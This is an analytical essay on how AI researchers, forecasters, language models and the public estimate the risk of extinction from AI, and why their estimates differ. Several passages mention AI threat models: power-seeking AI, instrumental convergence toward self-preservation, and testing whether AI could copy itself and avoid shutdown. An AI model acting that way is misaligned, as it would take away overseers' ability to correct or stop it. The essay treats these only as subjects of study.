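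Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, but the questions in the two surveys also differed. Neither figure measures whether researchers who favour caution have changed their own work, which is where numbness would matter most.

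### What the critics said

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part after reading the questions because many adopted an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI.

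The question that assumed machines would outperform people at everything produced the lowest mean for catastrophe, 9%. The direct questions, which did not make that assumption, produced higher means. Van Erven wanted the survey to specify a mechanism. The loss-of-control version partly did, and the researchers who received it gave higher estimates. A more specific survey might therefore have produced more alarming headlines.

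Dietterich's deeper complaint was that few respondents would have carried out a careful risk analysis. At the time, Grace replied to Scientific American that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers took the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should include the question. In the 2025 reply, Grace concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that many must be wrong, since they disagree so much, but argues that policymakers act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. The survey also refuted the reassuring claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. These are good reasons to do the survey, but they give no reason to think that 5% is closer to the truth than 1% or 20%.

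On framing, Grace points out that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The team also spent around $100,000 on payments to participants to reduce bias, which makes it less likely that the team was trying to bias the results in its funders' favor.

### Who stayed away

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and told Scientific American that busy senior people like her would often do the same. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those in industry 61% as likely. But highly cited respondents held similar views to the rest. Of those with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower,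 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their area. They may have more to lose by admitting that their life's work is dangerous, or they may remember earlier predictions about AI that failed. Mitchell also regretted that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics, an omission that reweighting the respondents can't correct.

Grace's best argument against response bias is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey to promote a cause. The self-selected Harvard audience gave a median of 50% to nearly the same question, so a sample full of campaigners would probably have produced a very different median.

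This argument doesn't address people like Dietterich, who did not take part because they disagreed. Grace suggests they might make up 10% of non-respondents, or about 1,570 people. If all of them would have put less than 5% on an extremely bad outcome, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the share of all invited researchers who gave at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. The median would drop below 5% only if about one in six non-respondents had declined for this reason. Grace's 10% comes from a question to people who declined the 2024 survey, and only twelve replied. Two of the twelve, or one in six, said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies are too few to rely on, but the result shows that the median is less secure than the *FAQ* implies.

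The response rate is ordinary for a long invitation list. AI Impacts compares it favourably with the 4% in a larger London survey. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes from the London survey that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat, which is the opposite of AI Impacts' conclusion.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Grace also considers whether researchers, like the graduates who switched from percentages to odds, write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. The argument is sensible, but it would have applied equally to the graduates, whose median still collapsed when they answered in odds. Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give somewhat higher estimates (a median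 of 9%), even though they must have come across other rare events to compare it with. However, the 2024 paper acknowledges that people may think a lot about a danger because it already worries them.

AI researchers have more practice with numbers than most people, and Grace is right that the collapse in the graduates' estimates has been observed only once. Giving half of the next sample the odds format would test whether researchers' estimates fall in the same way.

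Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still treat extinction and disempowerment as a single outcome in the version of the paper published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Grace names this as one of the survey's weaknesses, because nobody knows how much of the 5% is for everyone dying. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about those. The headlines about wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the answers support. The combined question also makes avoidance harder to detect, because a researcher who dislikes thinking about everyone dying can answer it while picturing people surviving under the control of machines. If AI Impacts asked about the two outcomes separately and researchers gave a much lower figure for extinction, it would still have to find out whether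 they considered extinction less likely or just found it harder to think about.

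## Why groups of specialists disagree

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered alone, in about 15 minutes. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts argued about threats to humanity for four months and could earn money for persuading others. If specialists disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's reasons, the tournament should have narrowed their disagreement.

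Participants explained their forecasts in writing and revised them after discussion in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. They couldn't reward accuracy about the year 2100, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer and scored higher the closer they came. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts:

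| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive (extinction) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were impartially weighing clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. They add that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant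 dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants would be. But an unbiased person who expects the danger to come from AI far more powerful than today's would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of mostly anonymous usernames, and another wondered whether team loyalties had made people stubborn.

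A smaller project gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, writing and talking by video, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events contributed to the worried group's fall, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Karger told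 Rodriguez and Harris that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress on the tournament questions that had resolved by 2025, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

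In climate technology, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields had expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, but most individuals in both would have done better by assuming that nothing would change.

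The four AI results still give a reason to prefer the experts' view of AI progress. All four came from the same wave of improvement in language models, so it is safer to count them as a single surprise. On that basis, a reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favour the experts on this subject by about 2.5 to 1 (24.6 divided by 9.7). The results are much weaker evidence about extinction risk, because people's accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk.

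The Olympiad forecast is also relevant to the avoidance hypothesis. Superforecasters gave AI only about a quarter of the chance of winning a mathematics medal that experts gave it. They evidently doubted that AI would advance quickly even when the outcome threatened nobody's life, so avoidance of thoughts about death isn't needed to explain their low estimates of extinction risk.

Superforecasters have since changed their view of AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating of how much AI will matter by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, while experts' rose by 0.20. Both groups now give a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that outperforms skilled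 professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, superforecasters expect it around 2047 and experts around 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters in a separate survey came close on most of the 2025 benchmarks it reviews but underestimated progress on one cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

If superforecasters and AI experts agreed on when AGI would arrive, much of the gap between their extinction estimates would probably remain. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Part of the rise may come from other dangers, because the new question didn't say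 that AI had to cause the extinction.

### A 25% and a 21.5% that measure different things

Other groups of experts have given much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, the mean was 34%, and nobody answered below 5%.

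The summit survey's average is far higher than the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts, but the tournament asked only about extinction by AI, whereas the summit survey covered every cause and included disempowerment. One of the leaders put extinction itself below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Many others may have given similar answers, which the average would not show. The organisers had also invited people because they work on preventing such disasters, and one critic complained that they drew mostly on a single cluster of ideas within the field.

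*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that sound even more alarming. They come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of that.

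Most of this difference comes from how the two studies defined "catastrophic". In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, a million deaths, $100 billion of financial damage, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy was enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though not all of those crimes involved AI.

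The answer format may have raised the Delphi estimates too. According to the wording MIT FutureTech gives, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A person with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, giving "catastrophic" 20%. Some experts surely thought harder than that, but a tendency towards equal shares would help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even when the experts assumed sensible precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

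### Asking 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' basic question, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread, but single answers would still have varied only about a quarter as much as the researchers'.

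Comparing AI models' estimates with researchers' supports the avoidance hypothesis if we use medians, but counts against it if we use means. If fear holds people's estimates down, models should give higher ones, since they face no death of their own. The models' median is 10%, twice the researchers' 5%, but their mean is 10.2%, well below the researchers' 16.2%.

Models may also reproduce any tendency people have to play down extinction when they write. They could just as plausibly overstate the risk, because people who fear AI probably write more about its dangers than people who don't. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time, and some models may have been repeating published figures. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Their narrow range is therefore poor evidence that 10% is right, because 241 people who had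 all read the same article would also tend to agree.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments) to 13.2% at $16. Better reasoning may not explain this difference, even though expensive models are usually more capable. When Kauk had the same models reason for longer, their best estimates barely changed, although their answers gave more weight to the possibility that the risk is much higher. The difference may instead come from the models' training texts or how their developers taught them to discuss AI.

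Models would be more useful in experiments that researchers can't run on people. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. Researchers could also ask half of the models for odds instead of a probability. If those models' estimates fell as sharply as the college graduates' did, researchers could explain the drop without appealing to human fear.

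### Five explanations

**Selection into a field.** People who find AI frightening are more likely to make a career of preventing disaster. Suppose 1,000 students read the arguments about AI extinction risk, and 900 then estimate the risk at 1% and 100 at 20%. If half of the worried students and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 50 people who say 20% and 18 who say 1%. The median estimate among these recruits is 20%, while the median among all 1,000 students is 1%.

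Recruitment may have affected the tournament's results. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually committed to the subject. In the 2023 project, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, helped find the worried participants. The institute's 2026 panel, which draws on computer science, economics, industry and policy, gave lower estimates. Its median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, whereas the tournament's AI experts had said 12% without assuming rapid progress. The two groups answered four years apart, so news in the meantime may also explain part of the difference.

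Selection would also explain why the gap between experts and superforecasters isn't unique to AI. A reader of the tournament's results pointed out that experts on nuclear war put the chance of extinction from it at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, compared with eight times for AI. The AI gap looks much larger in percentage points only because both groups' estimates are higher. People who study nuclear war have probably also chosen a danger that already worried them.

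AI researchers in general may be selected for low concern about extinction, since anyone who thinks AI will end the world has a good reason not to build it.

**Information.** In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, those least concerned about catastrophe were also least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Unfamiliarity may reduce concern, though people who are less concerned also have less reason to read about safety. The 2023 sceptics had studied the worried group's arguments for weeks and did not change their views. Information probably explains differences between newcomers and specialists, as at the Harvard book talk, better than differences among specialists.

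The 2023 sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both groups reasoned from past cases but disagreed about which ones resemble AI. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Arguments of this kind can turn small disagreements into large ones. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of a disaster from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the steps before it have happened:

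- People become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an affordable price (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Safe systems prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%).
- Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion (65%).

The product is about 14%. A sceptic who halved every figure would get 0.8%, one sixteenth of Carlsmith's result. Differences of a factor of two at each step can therefore produce a gap twice as wide as the one between the tournament's two groups, without anyone being frightened or dishonest.

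Early evidence may do little to settle such a dispute. The 2023 participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it about a 1% chance.

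Specialists may disagree about AI risk partly because of their professional and financial interests. Employees of AI companies gain if the public trusts their products, and AI safety organisations gain if donors are worried. But forecasts on the institute's panel mostly did not differ by profession, which suggests that these interests did not shape them strongly. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. These forecasts were about AI's progress and use, however, so company staff could agree with everyone else about progress and still play down the danger.

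The 2023 sceptics expected AI to become the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. Yet the two groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would lead to extinction or some other very bad outcome within 1,000 years. A supporter of the avoidance hypothesis could say that the sceptics had moved the danger to a time after their own deaths.

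The tournament's superforecasters probably weren't avoiding the thought of mass death, since they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was 50 times as likely as one caused by AI. They also wanted action on AI despite their low estimates of its risk. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. One of the 2023 sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

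On this evidence, selection and different choices of past cases explain more of the gap than avoidance does, but none of these studies set out to separate the five explanations. The following tests could:

| Explanation | Possible test | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Ask students for estimates before they choose careers, then follow them | Future safety researchers are already more worried than their classmates |
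| Information | Randomly assign newcomers to a long course on both sides' arguments | Their estimates move closer together |
| Base rates and causal models | Ask both groups about unprecedented but harmless events | They differ about as much as they do on extinction |
| Interest | Follow people as they change employers or sell shares | Estimates change with what people stand to gain |
| Avoidance | Have a random half of participants write about their own death first | Estimates of extinction fall, but estimates of harmless AI advances don't |

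Some of these tests would be slow or hard to interpret. A person who leaves an AI company and then gives a higher estimate may have left because they were already growing worried. The avoidance test would need far more people than the 88 superforecasters who answered the tournament's AI questions, so researchers would have to run it on the public and hope the result carries over.

### Denial and apocalyptic thinking

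Campaigners who worry about AI accuse sceptics of denial, and sceptics accuse them of apocalyptic thinking, the old habit of believing that the end is near and that a few people have foreseen it. Each side can use its charge to explain away anything the other says, treating an estimate of 0.1% as a symptom of fear or one of 50% as a symptom of apocalyptic belief. A reader who accepted both charges would have to dismiss nearly everyone whose estimate differed from their own.

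A motive can explain why somebody holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. A patient may insist that a lump is harmless because she dreads cancer, but many lumps are harmless, and it takes a biopsy to find out whether hers is. Likewise, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% out of fear and be right, and a campaigner who has always been drawn to stories about the end of the world might be right about AI.

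Evidence of bias matters when a reader is relying on someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and then hears a specialist say that it is. The reader believes the specialist would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. If the reader then learns that the specialist would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, the warning carries no information and the reader should return to 10%. The reader shouldn't go below 10%, because a biased warning isn't evidence of safety, just as proof that a sceptic is in denial isn't evidence of danger.

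Bias matters less when a specialist offers an argument that readers can check. Carlsmith's four figures multiply to 14% whatever his motives were, and readers can replace any figure they doubt. A biased author may have left out opposing arguments, so readers still have reason to look for them.

Every group has a motive, so critics also need evidence that a group's motive changes its estimates, and preferably by how much. If an experiment found that fear of death lowers superforecasters' estimates by a third, readers could correct the 0.38% to 0.57%. The AI experts' 3% would still be about five times as high. To explain the whole gap, fear would have to lower the superforecasters' estimate by about seven eighths, a far larger effect than experiments on death reminders give reason to expect.

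The evidence that clear-headed people worry less about extinction from AI has gaps. The tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but the median of 0.24% among the top-scoring AI experts came from only five people. Superforecasters as a group scored higher only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

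The best-documented errors and distortions are unrelated to fear of death or love of prophecy. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so a reader who now expects AGI by 2070 has a reason to prefer their later figure of 1% to their original 0.225%. The organisers invited the safety leaders because of their work on these dangers, so the leaders' 25% estimate is a poor guide to what an impartial person would conclude after studying the subject.

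## The warnings of September 2026 and the public response

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" even though the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Coxon wanted the companies to coordinate, but according to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he thought they should not settle questions of safety among themselves.

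Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, responded the same day, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to TMTPost's Chinese summary of his post, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he thought Anthropic took the danger seriously but had no way yet to keep a superintelligent AI under control, and no clear sign that it would find one. He considered today's models low-risk but worried about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people.

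News outlets reported Hubinger's estimate differently. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) put it at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) puts it at 10% "without proper safeguards". A 10% risk without proper safeguards would be a 5% risk overall if such safeguards had an even chance of arriving and would remove the danger completely.

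Either version is far above most specialists' estimates. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by AI before 2050 at 1.1%. Coxon gave up a job, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction. He opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, instead called for mandatory safeguards and testing.

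### What Americans told pollsters

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico within a week of Coxon's post. Of these, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Before the warnings, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) had reported a much lower figure among 3,008 registered voters, but its question was also more demanding.

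| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | May 29–June 3 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First (The Express Tribune) | September 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30 | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

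A writer could use these three polls to put the share of Americans who fear extinction by AI at 17%, 27%, 37%, 63% or 73%. The Politico majority depends on respondents who chose "moderate", an answer that would suit someone with no firm opinion. The Quinnipiac question was about something that "could potentially" happen, and a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned.

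These majorities are consistent with the surveys in which the median American put the risk at a few percent. "Moderate" has no number attached, and people might well consider a 5% chance of everyone dying a moderate risk or worse. The percentages are also unreliable, since people's answers fall sharply when pollsters ask for odds instead.

The polls count against the strongest form of the avoidance hypothesis. Trippenbach and colleagues thought much of the public might be unable to engage with the idea of extinction. In September 2026 the public heard the idea in very blunt terms, and in polls soon afterwards fewer than a quarter of Americans dismissed it. However, answering a poll question takes only slight engagement, and someone can do it without picturing extinction.

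People may also have had different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which suggests that many fear both. But someone who mainly expects terrorists to misuse AI may see little point in the kind of control research Hubinger leads.

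Fear of extinction does not make people hostile to AI in general either. A study reported in March 2026 found that most respondents rejected extreme negative views of the technology, and the CBS poll found optimism about scientific advances as well as worry. Many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed were also both hopeful and worried.

### Concern since 2023

YouGov has tracked public concern by repeatedly asking Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In an early poll of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. The figures were 18% and 25% in a November 2023 poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). YouGov (2025) reported an increase since March of that year, so concern was growing well before Coxon resigned.

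By September 2026, the trend had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in another poll that month, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

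The split between conservatives and liberals is more likely to come from people following politicians they trust than from reminders of death. Trump promotes AI and dismisses talk of extinction, which gives his supporters a reason to worry less and his opponents a reason to worry more. The split could also fit terror management theory, which predicts that reminders of death push groups with different values apart, but both groups are equally mortal and heard the same warnings.

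The political gap was narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Equal shares of both groups thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain. Perhaps Trump's supporters and opponents differ more in how willing they are to call themselves worried than in how likely they think a catastrophe is. This is only a guess, because the polls asked different questions and grouped respondents differently.

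None of these polls isolates the effect of the September warnings. Public First has no earlier reading on the same question, and the YouGov comparison covers three years in which AI changed enormously. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March 2026, on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The answers had hardly changed, with 53% now expecting more harm. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings, but the worry was about AI's effects in general.

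### Two percent who put it first

Jain's poll provides the best evidence of a gap between belief and priority. In it, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

Expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter considered it a top issue. If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without making AI a priority, about 2% expected it and put AI in their top two issues. That is around 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Both percentages are approximate because of rounding.

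Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. A person who can pick only two issues and is worried about rent and a sick parent may pick the economy and healthcare and still care a good deal about AI. Coleman and colleagues' ranking of eight goals showed a similar pattern. In open-ended surveys, where people name problems in their own words, few mention AI.

Jain's figures also can't show that the public heard the September warnings and failed to respond, because they date from early summer, three months before Coxon's post. To show that belief rose and priorities did not, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions before and after the warnings.

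### How much did people want done?

Support for restraint was widespread in September. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risk, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of Americans saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. Some of them presumably judged that the benefits were worth the risk, which needs no special psychological explanation.

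Quinnipiac offered more options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, but another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. When a poll has no middle option, some people who want a slowdown probably choose the pause, so the 48% may include many of them.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost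 as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to a self-driving truck.

These polls don't show what people will do, because answering one takes little effort. There is little evidence on protest. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph can't establish how many people protested elsewhere, and a weekday hearing is a poor test of turnout, even though a movement with the support of half the country might be expected to draw more people.

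The warnings did draw some responses. A city council held a hearing, a senator demanded binding rules, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that they should slow down. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body, according to a headline in The Express Tribune. Data centres also became a prominent issue in the midterm elections, although voters can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without thinking about extinction.

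These actions came more from officials and executives than from ordinary citizens. But officials and executives respond to public opinion, and voters who told pollsters that AI frightened them may have had an influence that protest attendance doesn't measure.

### Resigning, speaking out or carrying on

Coxon's accusation is the most directly relevant to numbness because it concerns people who build the technology. If they believe the technology could kill everyone and still keep building it, they may be numb in Lifton's sense.

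Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after publishing an estimate above 10%. Staying doesn't by itself show whether a researcher is numb to the danger or committed to the work. But Hubinger's job is to make AI safer, and someone who thinks the danger is real has an obvious reason to keep doing that job. He also announced his estimate publicly while working for a company with an interest in public trust, which someone who had pushed the danger out of mind would not do.

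It is harder to explain why researchers who make models more powerful would stay. One explanation is that a company barely lowers the risk by stopping alone. Suppose its leaders think the chance of extinction is 10% if every company races, 9.9% if theirs alone drops out, and 5% if all of them slow down. If they dropped out, they would lose the business and lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Leaders who felt the full horror of a 10% risk could still keep racing while they begged their rivals to agree to a joint slowdown.

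Amodei's essay fits this pattern, because he asked the companies to slow down together. So does Trump's worry about China, which applies the same reasoning to countries. Coxon called for coordination but, according to TMTPost's summary, feared that the worldwide race might be hard to avoid anyway. The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a highly paid job without feeling guilty. An observer can't tell from the racing alone whether a company is trapped or making excuses, but a company that refused a workable agreement could no longer credibly claim to be trapped.

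Coxon's resignation is equally hard to interpret. He may have felt the danger more than his colleagues did, or judged that a public warning would do more good than another year of work. Researchers who wanted to study numbness in the laboratories would have to ask the people who stay what they feel and what they think leaving would achieve, because news coverage is skewed toward those who post on X.

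### Why a person might expect disaster and stay at home

Numbing is one of several possible explanations for why people who rate the risk as high do little about it. Quinnipiac found 38% of Americans *very* concerned, which doesn't suggest general numbness, but the poll didn't ask respondents how likely they thought extinction was. Numbing would be a better explanation if many people who thought extinction likely also said they were unconcerned.

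Shallow answers could produce the same pattern. A voter who had never thought about extinction might tell a pollster that it is likely, then choose the economy as a top issue a minute later because that is what occupies her. YouGov's polls give slight evidence that people hold such views loosely. When one survey asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned. In the early poll that named AI, 46% were, although AI is a technology too. The surveys took place at different times, but the AI researchers' estimates also rose when the question was more specific.

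Pollsters could call people back a month later to tell who is numb to the risk and who made up an answer on the spot. A numb person should give about the same probability again, because they believe it even if they feel nothing about it. Someone who made up an answer could easily give a different one.

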